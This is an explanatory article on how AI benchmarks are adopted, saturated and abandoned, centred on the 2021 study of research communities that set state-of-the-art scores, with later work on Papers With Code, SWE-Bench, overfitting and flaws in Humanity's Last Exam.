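# Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks: how benchmarks are adopted, saturated and abandoned

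## Benchmarks, leaderboards and how the 2021 study turned them into data

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* is a study of the people and institutions that compete for the best scores on standard tests of artificial intelligence. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Pablo Barredo, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2021. They linked around 2,000 scores on 25 popular tests to the papers that reported them. They then looked at who had written those papers, which universities and companies the writers came from, and how groups behaved after they or a rival had done well.

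The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study with the University of Cambridge and two Spanish universities, Oviedo and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, according to the Commission's news summary *AI research* (2021). The study was part of AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded two of the four authors.

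Bernard Koch, co-author of a prize-winning 2021 paper on how machine-learning researchers reuse datasets, told AIhub that research communities in the field agree on a problem, pick a dataset they think represents it, and measure progress by the best results on that dataset. The practice goes back to a state-led programme of the 1980s that made shared datasets the standard evidence of technical progress. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations, later made its competitive side famous. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes competition for higher rankings as the main way the field has advanced. It also notes that the practice looks odd to a statistician, because machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet instead of locking it away.

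The European Commission summary makes the plausible point that the more influential a benchmark becomes, the more careers and project funding may depend on doing well on it. The summary also dates a boom in benchmarking from 2016 and describes it as gradually replacing older ways of judging research, such as peer review. The claim about replacement seems too strong, since journals and conferences still review the papers in which the scores appear.

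### What the terms mean

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A typical example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains more than 100,000 questions about short passages of text. A system's score depends on how well its answers match those that people gave. A *leaderboard* is a public table of the results reported on a benchmark. The *state of the art*, or SOTA, is the best of those results up to a given date, not a general level of technique as in ordinary speech.

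*Adoption* means that people other than a benchmark's makers use it. SQuAD became a shared yardstick only once other teams started reporting scores on it, and many released benchmarks are never adopted.

Saturation and stagnation are easy to confuse. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. If five systems all answer 97 or 98 percent of the questions correctly, and some of the remaining questions have faulty answer keys, the ranking among the five means very little. A benchmark has *stagnated* when scores stop improving or the top scores bunch together, at any level. If nobody has got past 60 percent for three years, the benchmark has stagnated, even though there is plenty of room for improvement. Saturation suggests that the test has become too easy, while stagnation might mean that the problem is hard or simply that everyone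 has lost interest. The wording is not settled in the literature, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that saturation has no agreed operational definition.

A benchmark can also change category. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) sorts benchmarks by how their scores have changed over time. It gives ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as an example of continued growth, but most new models now score close to ImageNet's ceiling.

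*Abandonment* means that a benchmark stops getting new results or is formally withdrawn, whether or not it is saturated. In *The waves of progress in AI*, Ott (2022) placed each benchmark in one class per year. The active benchmarks in a given year were all those introduced by the end of the previous year, minus those that had "disbanded". If ten benchmarks appeared in one year and three disbanded in the next, seven would count as active in that second year. Any such count can be wrong, because a benchmark that seems abandoned may get new results later.

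### Papers With Code and the 25 benchmarks

Studying the competitors on many benchmarks at once required having the results in one place. Papers With Code, a free website that has since closed, gathered them. Its leaderboard for each benchmark listed each system's name, score and date, with links to the paper and any public code. CodeSOTA's *How it works*, a page from a would-be successor, gives an idea of the site's size, with 79,817 papers and 9,327 benchmarks preserved from seven years of research.

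Twenty-five benchmarks is a small fraction of that. The study used popular ones, which seems unavoidable for its purpose, because a leaderboard with only two entries reveals little about how researchers overtake one another. Its roughly 2,000 results average about 80 per benchmark, enough to reveal rivalries and long-running participants. The sample leaves out benchmarks that attracted few participants, so the study does not extend its results beyond the selection.

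The selection ranges widely within machine learning. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* records that it includes CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and version 1.1 of SQuAD. The datasets that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite give a fair idea of the rest. Many concern images and video: finding objects in photographs, labelling street scenes, estimating human poses, recognising actions in film clips, and sharpening low-resolution pictures. The language datasets cover translation, question answering, identifying names of people and places, and telling favourable reviews from hostile ones. Others involve speech recognition, Atari video games, and filling gaps in databases of linked facts. None of the cited datasets involves robotics, which the researchers mention as an area to which others could extend the method.

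Each row of a leaderboard supplied a score and a date, and the paper behind it supplied its authors' names and institutions. Combining them turns a ranking of systems into a record of which people, from which organisations, reported what and when. Like the leaderboard, this record omits unpublished results, such as those of a company that tested a system but never released the score, or a team that tried for a record, fell short and wrote nothing up.

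### From scores to a front

The *SOTA front* is the curve traced, in date order, by the results that set a new best score on a benchmark. A *SOTA jump* is the gain when a result beats the previous best. In an invented example of the calculation, three teams report five scores on a benchmark marked out of 100.

| Order | Team | Authors of the paper | Score | Best so far | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
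| 1 | A | Ana, Ben | 80 | 80 | first result |
| 2 | B | Dev | 78 | 80 | none |
| 3 | A | Ana, Ben, Carla | 84 | 84 | 4 |
| 4 | C | Eli, Fay | 83 | 84 | none |
| 5 | B | Ben, Carla, Dev | 85 | 85 | 1 |

The front runs 80, 84, 85, with jumps of 4 points and 1 point. Two results fall below it. Team C's 83 would have been a record one step earlier, so whether a result lands on the front depends on timing as well as quality. When lower scores are better, as with the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, the front follows the lowest score so far.

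Gains in benchmark scores are hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 80% to 84% removes a fifth of the remaining errors (4 out of 20), while going from 84% to 85% removes a sixteenth. But the smaller gain may have taken far more work if it came near the benchmark's ceiling. There is also no fixed way to convert a point on a translation benchmark into points in an Atari game.

*The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier version of the study by the same four authors, with Barredo listed first. They presented it on 4 September 2020 at EPAI 2020, a workshop on measuring progress in AI whose organisers wanted better evidence for policymakers. Its abstract refers to "over twenty" benchmarks and to "breakthroughs", whereas the journal version has a sample of 25 benchmarks and uses the term "performance jumps". The later term is better, because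 Team B's single point in the table is a jump but hardly anyone would call it a breakthrough. The general approach and much of the abstract's wording stayed the same. The journal abstract adds the main finding, that communities which persevere and span several institutions, especially those mixing universities with companies, were more likely to improve the best scores.

### From papers to communities

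That finding depends on what counts as a community. The 2021 abstract refers to "links between researchers and institutions (that is, communities) beyond the standard co-authorship relations". These links might be another kind of tie, such as two labs competing on the same benchmark, or they might be groups that emerge from many papers taken together, including people who never wrote one together. The second reading is better supported, because the words in brackets equate the links with communities and the European Commission summary describes "communities of long-term collaboration".

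The invented table contains such a group. Suppose that Ana and Ben work at a university, and Carla and Dev at a company. Ana and Dev have never written a paper together, but the papers behind the scores of 80, 84 and 85 share authors, which links all four people into one *hybrid community*, meaning a community that includes both universities and companies. One community therefore set all three records, even though the leaderboard shows team B taking the record from team A, because the competing teams exchanged some of their members.

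With four people this is obvious by eye. With the authors of hundreds of papers it takes an algorithm, because shared authors tend to connect nearly everyone to everyone else through somebody. Among the works that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite is a 2004 article by Aaron Clauset, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore on finding communities in very large networks. igraph, a software library for analysing networks, credits the same three authors with its "fast greedy" method. The method looks for the division of a network with the highest *modularity*, a measure of how far the links inside groups outnumber those that chance would produce. The Network Science Data and Models' *Clustering & Community Detection 1* gives the formula as

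Q = (1/2M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2M) δ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Here M is the number of links in the network, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if persons i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of links person i has. The term kᵢkⱼ/2M is roughly the number of links expected between i and j if everyone kept the same number of links but had random partners. Two people with many links would often be linked by chance, so a link between them counts for less. The last term, δ, is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, which restricts the sum to pairs within groups.

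In the example, a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev have five links among them (every pair except Ana and Dev), and Eli and Fay have one, so M is 6. Putting all six people in one group gives a modularity of 0, as it would for any network. Putting the first four in one group and Eli and Fay in another gives about 0.28, the highest value possible for this network.

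The greedy method starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union raises modularity most, or lowers it least. Here it first pairs Eli with Fay, then Ana with Ben (or an equally good pair), then adds Carla and Dev one after the other. The final merger puts everybody together and brings the score back down to 0. The University of Chieti-Pescara's *Greedy maximization* explains that the algorithm then keeps the stage with the highest modularity. The method is very fast, but it tends to find somewhat lower modularity than slower methods do because it never undoes a merger that turns out badly.

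Once the groups are defined, we can measure how evenly they share the records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite an article on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares. In the table, team A set two of the three records and team B set one, so the index by team is 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. The index by community is 1, the maximum, because a single community set all three. Whether one group appears to monopolize the leaderboard therefore depends on whether records are counted by team or by community.

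The label "hybrid" depends just as much on where the boundaries fall. Splitting the four collaborators into one pair of Ana and Ben and another of Carla and Dev replaces the hybrid community with a university group and a company group that have some joint papers. Modularity falls to about 0.13 under that split, which counts against it here. In a real network, where people change employers and some papers have dozens of authors, the difference in modularity between two divisions can be much smaller, and a different algorithm could reasonably place the boundaries elsewhere.

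## Which research communities improved the best scores

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that hybrid membership, multiple institutions and perseverance were associated with better scores. The first two traits overlap, because a hybrid community always spans several institutions. If hybrid communities do well, communities with several institutions will tend to do well too, even if a partnership between two universities brings no advantage.

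According to the European Commission, a community was also more likely to beat the existing best score if it included a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* summarizes the findings and adds that the communities that dominated the state of the art consisted mostly of American or Asian universities working with such companies.

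A community can set most of the records without having a higher success rate than others. Suppose that hybrid communities report 600 of 800 results and set 60 of the 80 records. They hold three quarters of the records, but only 10% of their results are records, the same rate as for everyone else. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would reflect their dominance but not the equal success rates. Similarly, countries with many AI researchers will set many records even if their success rates are no higher than those of other countries.

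The researchers also compared activity, performance jumps and efficiency. In the invented leaderboard above, teams A and B were equally active, with two results each, but A set two records and B set one. If efficiency means records per result, A was twice as efficient. This measure leaves out computing, because a name, a score and a date don't show how much of it a system needed.

According to the study's abstract, improving the state of the art "becomes a watershed for many community members". The researchers followed people's trajectories, so a watershed is presumably a point where a trajectory changes. The abstract doesn't specify how it changes. A team might defend its record, move to a harder benchmark or drop the problem, and a successful academic might take a job at a company. This complicates the finding about perseverance. If success affects whether people carry on, some communities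 may have persevered because they set a record, and not the other way round.

The study is about how people behave around benchmarks. It does not measure how fast benchmarks saturate or how soon researchers abandon them.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Perseverance could look effective even if nobody learned anything from earlier attempts. If every result had a 10% chance of setting a record, whoever reported it, a community with one result would have a 10% chance of setting a record, while a community with ten would have a 65% chance of setting at least one.

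Size could produce the hybrid result in much the same way. If one researcher in five works at a company and groups form at random, about a third of pairs will be mixed, compared with nearly nine in ten groups of ten. Bigger groups also tend to report more results. Unless the comparison holds size and the number of attempts fixed, hybrid communities could lead because they are large.

Papers With Code lacked many published results and all unpublished ones. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* estimates the website's coverage from 20 randomly chosen datasets. Of the 365 citing papers it checked, 14 had new best scores, which implies about 291 such papers in all. The website had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about a fifth to about a half. Coverage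 is probably better for famous benchmarks, but a missing record distorts the data more than a missing ordinary result. If an unlisted team had scored 86 before team B reached 85, the data would wrongly credit B with a record.

Choosing popular benchmarks also affects the results. Companies have more reason to compete where there is more publicity, and academic communities will set all the records on an obscure benchmark if no company competes on it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues are right not to extend their results beyond the benchmarks they selected.

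The hardest explanation to rule out seems to be that companies have more data, computing power and staff. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect evidence from citations. It compares papers by academic, corporate and mixed teams, measuring citations three years after publication on a logarithmic scale. Mixed teams were 0.49 ahead of academic ones, and 0.33 ahead after controlling for team size, seniority, authors' previous citation record, field and year. About two thirds of the gap therefore remained, although one passage of the article says that the advantage of mixed teams "goes away" with such controls.

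Among papers by mixed teams, the most cited tended to have both their first and last authors in industry. Liang and colleagues assume that authors in these two positions provide most of the guidance. Mixed teams with academics in both positions had less impact. This is evidence against the idea that mixing itself helps, and it fits better with the researchers' guess that industry leads because of its data, computing power and people.

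The same article counts state-of-the-art models directly. Around 2012 most came from academia, but in 2022 purely corporate teams produced 25 and purely academic teams two. The sample probably favours companies, because a model needed at least 1,000 citations and a place in large projects to be included. The count doesn't contradict the 2021 study, which classified communities, while Liang and colleagues classified single papers by who wrote them. A paper written entirely inside Google can still belong to a hybrid community if its authors often publish with academics elsewhere.

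In language research, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found no clear difference in how many state-of-the-art papers industry and academia published, but industry's average improvement was more than twice academia's. Extreme cases can skew averages like this, and the largest gain was 255%, by a multilingual model from industry in 2020. The lowest figure was −18.8%, from academia, which shows that a claim to the state of the art can be wrong.

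### A later test on programming benchmarks

SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real faults from open-source Python software, allows a rough check on more recent systems. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) classified everyone who had submitted results to two SWE-Bench leaderboards by September 2025. The Lite leaderboard has 300 tasks, and the Verified leaderboard has 500 that OpenAI curated. The score is the percentage of faults a system repairs.

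| Submitter | Entries on Lite | Best on Lite | Entries on Verified | Best on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 25 | 60.3% | 42 | 67.6% |
| Academia and industry | 12 | 47.0% | 13 | 64.6% |
| Industry only | 32 | 60.0% | 74 | 76.8% |

Of the three groups, mixed submitters, which include university spin-off companies, had the lowest top score on both leaderboards. They also made the fewest attempts, so some of the gap would be expected by chance. Their median score was higher than academia's, at 46.2% against 36.4% on Verified, with a smaller lead on Lite. Martinez and Franch advise research centres to seek partners in industry, and the medians support this advice but the top scores do not.

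Company entries on Verified scored significantly higher than academic ones. But the first entries on both leaderboards came from academia, when no entry scored much above 20%. Companies arrived later and built on better language models, so a fair comparison would match entries by date.

Authors' affiliations also leave out much of what a result depended on. The top system on Lite, ExpeRepair, came from a collaboration between academic institutions, but it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The result is academic by authorship, although it depended on a company's data and computing power. A network of co-authors would not show that dependence, and the label "hybrid" may be less informative for language-model research than it was for the work that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined.

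### Looking below the front

According to the European Commission, the main conclusion of the 2021 study is that a breakthrough should have to meet several criteria, not only beat the previous best score. The aim is to discourage merely incremental work and identify innovative research with practical uses. Research can be more innovative without scoring higher. In their citation analysis, Liang and colleagues found that academic teams drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work than corporate teams did, although corporate teams produced most of the top-scoring models.

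Resource use is another criterion, and it can make a result valuable even if it sets no record. Team C's 83 in the invented leaderboard fell just short of the best score, but many users would prefer the system if it needed a tenth as much computation. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* lists other merits that results below the best score may have, including lower bias, better interpretability (how easily people can understand how a system works) and usefulness for more kinds of task. Such results are also needed to calculate any success rate, because a list of records leaves out the failures. However, journals and conferences still reward high scores when choosing papers.

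### Fast progress and the risk of overfitting

The European Commission describes a "challenge-solve-and-replace" cycle, in which researchers compete on a benchmark until they have largely solved it, and a harder one then replaces it. One example is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts that after the leading scores on MMLU had bunched together, MMLU-Pro followed with harder questions and controls on the order of the answers.

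Very quick progress on a benchmark can be a warning sign that the field is *overfitting*. A system overfits when it does well on a particular test by exploiting features that do not carry over to other data. This can happen without cheating. If thousands of researchers try ideas on the same test questions and keep whatever raises the score, some of what they keep will have worked by luck.

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that ImageNet, the most famous benchmark of the 2010s, supported real improvements in image classifiers for nearly a decade despite intense competition. Much the same was true of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories on which more than 15,000 papers reported results. Hardt still accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks and is particularly drawn to the claim that they give big technology companies a structural advantage.

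The best evidence on whether models overfit to benchmarks comes from new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers built by following the original procedures. Existing models were less accurate on the new sets, by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. However, the models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and their lead grew. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old test. The new images were probably slightly harder.

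Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset that matched ImageNet in scale but differed drastically in other ways. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Contests on the website Kaggle provide similar evidence. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that rankings on Kaggle's public leaderboards were a very good guide to rankings on data the organisers had kept private, even with thousands of teams taking part. The paper expresses deep surprise that overfitting had caused so little trouble.

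*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives similarity between models as one possible reason. If a new model answers most questions the same way as its predecessors, testing it adds few new chances of a lucky fit. Hardt had also argued, with Avrim Blum, that the danger is smaller when researchers check only whether they have beaten the previous best score. Ignoring lower scores wastes information about cost and method, but it may have helped to keep the test sets usable.

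This is good evidence against the claim that heavy competition must ruin a benchmark, but weaker evidence against the European Commission's other worry, that progress may not translate to the real world. The models' ranking carried over from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures did not. A hospital that wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong learns little from the classifier's rank.

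Hardt also thinks the stability of the ImageNet years does not fully extend to language models. A worse model may rank higher because more of its training text resembled the test. Language models train on huge amounts of internet text, and nobody outside the developer can tell how much of it did. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. A second problem is that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

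## Which benchmarks researchers and developers choose

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues started from benchmarks that were already popular. Other researchers have studied adoption itself by counting how often people use each benchmark. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) did this for the whole field in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using the same website, Papers With Code.

Koch and colleagues downloaded the site's records on 16 June 2021 and found 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers linked to them. The links were noisy because the site could count a paper as using a dataset when the paper only mentioned its name several times. So they kept a link only if the paper and the dataset shared a task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. They also dropped datasets used only by their makers. Their main analysis covered 2,063 datasets, 26,691 papers and 133 of the larger *task communities*.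 A task community is all the papers on one task, whether or not their authors have worked together.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is better known from statistics on income. It compares every dataset with every other:

G = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so the researchers multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). An index of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. Two invented communities, each with 100 uses of four datasets, show the difference.

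| Community | Uses of each dataset | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| Uneven | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.60 |

In the uneven community, the differences add up to 360, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 gives 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60.

By 2020 the median task community also had an index of 0.60. The index for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures, is 0.63. After allowing for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimated that the index had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration grew more slowly in language research, and whether it grew there at all depended on the details of the statistical model.

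Many of the dominant datasets were made for other tasks. In the median community, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of use, compared with 71.9% in computer vision and only 27.4% in language research. Image generation was an extreme case, with just 7.49% of papers testing on a dataset made for that purpose. In the median community, 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for the task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. A well-known dataset makes a result easier to compare and probably easier to publish. Unless researchers' reasons for choosing familiar datasets change, making more datasets is unlikely to spread attention more evenly.

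Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. This understates the concentration, because the count omitted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which came from a dissertation missing from the database of affiliations. Including them would have reduced the number of institutions to seven. Koch and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for some of this concentration, since large datasets are expensive and few organisations have access to medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. They worry, however, that a few rich institutions end up deciding which problems the field works on. The counts show that these institutions could do this, but don't show whether they have steered anyone's research.

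### From papers to company announcements

Papers With Code accepted a score only if it had appeared in a preprint repository, conference proceedings or a journal. That rule suited academic research, but according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers compare their models. Leading AI conferences usually take five to six months from submission to publication, whereas an announcement can appear on the same day as the model.

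The change makes the 2021 study hard to repeat, because its finding on hybrid communities depended on author lists, which company announcements often lack. Developers also choose which benchmark results to include in an announcement when they already know the results.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down Papers With Code in late July 2025. The site started in 2018 and joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to stay "neutral, open and free", according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) describes users getting server errors without notice. The address now leads to a page of trending papers run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

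Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes a set of evaluation tables and about 300,000 entries linking papers to code, so López-Moreno and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they count the historical benchmark tables among the losses that nobody can fully recover. However, the archive's records end in the summer of 2025, so benchmarks that are still in use will appear to have been abandoned then.

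Hugging Face's own leaderboards were a narrow replacement, since they required models to be publicly available on its platform. In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced a revival of Papers with Code at a new address, paperswithcode.co, in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. The new site accepts blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, and AI fills in much of the information about each submission. A week after the launch it had about 3,000 results, not many more than Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had for 25 benchmarks alone. Rogge had begun with prominent papers already known to hold top scores, which suits readers who want to know the state of the art but not a study of success rates.

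In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, the branch of AI that deals with networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. Such gaps make a new method look better than it is. They were less common for a group of datasets whose makers maintain a public leaderboard, which suggests that leaderboards may help prevent them. The 67.1% figure is probably too high, because the best of many published scores for a method is partly luck and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons.

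### What developers advertised in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231.

| Developers highlighting the benchmark | Share of the 231 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% |
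| 2 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% |
| 4 or 5 | 6.5% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% |

Of the 231 benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequent benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and it appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Preferences also differed by region. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which combines college-level questions with images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. Developers also disagreed about what the same test measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI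 moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Benchmark use is fragmented partly because many of the benchmarks are new. More than a quarter (28.1%) came out in 2025 itself, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Some will spread later, and fewer benchmarks would have a single user if use were counted over several years.

Benchmark authors increasingly work in industry. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. The gap was widest for the new benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, where 64.5% of authors were in industry and 27.9% in academia. Among those that Chinese developers highlighted, the industry and academic shares both rose, while the share from non-profit organisations fell.

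Developers also advertised results on benchmarks they had wholly or partly created. There were 36 of these, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. This creates a conflict of interest, because a developer can design a test around its model's strengths. But other developers sometimes adopt such tests. SWE-Bench Verified, which OpenAI curated, ranked seventh in popularity. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, which Baack and colleagues interpret as a sign that the practice is growing. Some skew towards recent benchmarks would be expected even without such growth, because the maker of a new benchmark is usually its first user.

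A single year of data can't establish such trends. The figures on authorship compare new benchmarks with all those still in use in 2025, so they exclude older ones that developers had already dropped. Baack and colleagues also left out technical reports and model cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks in more detail. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harm or safety, but this reflects what developers publicise, because they usually put such results in the model cards.

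### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

If developers chose benchmarks mainly for their quality, a damaging review should reduce a benchmark's use. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test case. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released its 2,500 expert-level questions in January 2025. They wanted a harder test because the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors submitted a question only if leading models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which expert reviewers and the organisers then narrowed down.

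This procedure favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail and the question passes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and that models can solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers then have to catch the faulty ones, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

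FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, published the review in July 2025. It found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. HLE's makers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. Their figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so the strictness of the rule explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

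The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified*, in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The uncertain questions may be correct, so the audit doesn't show that three quarters of HLE was faulty. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The audit came from Alibaba, whose own models are evaluated on HLE.

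Developers kept using HLE after the FutureHouse review. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of HLE's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the review. The review appeared about halfway through HLE's first year, so about half of the mentions would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. The review may still have slowed HLE's adoption, but nobody can tell without knowing how many mentions there would have been otherwise.

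Developers have practical reasons to keep using a flawed test. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 25.3% on HLE, so developers could still show large gains even if many answer keys were wrong. Scores on a corrected version also could not have been compared with those that rivals had already published. HLE's makers have since introduced a version they update regularly and, in September 2026, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

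Academic researchers also keep using flawed benchmarks, so marketing can't fully explain why these benchmarks survive. Ritzert looked at a group of old graph datasets that are small, leak test data, and often give graph methods no advantage over a simple neural network that ignores the graph. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five major groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used this group.

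### Concentration and fragmentation together

The concentration that Koch and colleagues found in 2021 is compatible with the fragmentation of 2025, because the two measures can rise together. Suppose that the uneven community above, with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses, gains six new datasets with one use each. Six of its ten datasets now have a single use, which looks like fragmentation. The Gini index also rises, from 0.60 to 0.79, even though the leading dataset's share of all uses falls from 70% to 66%. Koch and colleagues tend to describe a rising index as researchers using fewer datasets, but it can also rise because people keep trying new datasets that never catch on.

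The two groups of researchers also counted different things. Koch and colleagues compared datasets within one task at a time, whereas an announcement for a general-purpose model may cover mathematics, programming and images. They also excluded datasets that only their makers had used, while Baack and colleagues included benchmarks that only their own developer had highlighted. Both groups found a few dominant tests and many little-used ones, and Papers With Code also held many benchmarks with very few results. The evidence doesn't show that the field moved from one pattern to the other between 2021 and 2025.

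The dominant tests may now change faster. ImageNet stayed dominant for most of a decade, while 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were at most about three years old, and some of that year's favourites have since been retired. Models are also harder to compare when their developers report different benchmarks. If one announcement gives a score on GPQA Diamond and another doesn't, the second developer may have skipped the test or left out a poor result, and readers usually can't tell which.

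## How scores level off and benchmarks are retired

Many benchmarks attract too few results for their scores to level off. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Simon Ott and four colleagues examined Papers With Code records for 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more points in time. The rest had too few to show a trend, although gaps in the website's records probably account for some of these.

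To see why some datasets catch on, the researchers compared 20 popular and 20 unpopular ones that had their first results in 2018. The popular ones had a median of 14 papers and the unpopular ones two. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. The popular datasets also served more kinds of task, and their first or last authors more often came from a top company or university. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. A leaderboard may attract users, but makers who can afford to run one can also afford publicity, which may explain some of the popularity.

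### Growth, plateaus and late bursts

The researchers studied the shape of a SOTA front only if it had at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. Because some benchmarks use several performance measures, the 654 produced 1,079 curves in total. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort these curves into three groups.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share | Typical example |
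|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (actions in video clips) |
| A plateau, then a late burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins as graphs) |

The clustering can't separate saturation from stagnation, because the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 at its lowest score to 1 at its highest. A benchmark whose scores levelled off at 60% therefore looks the same as one whose scores levelled off at 99%. The researchers write in the abstract that a large fraction of benchmarks "quickly trends towards near-saturation", but the curves support only the weaker claim that about a third levelled off early.

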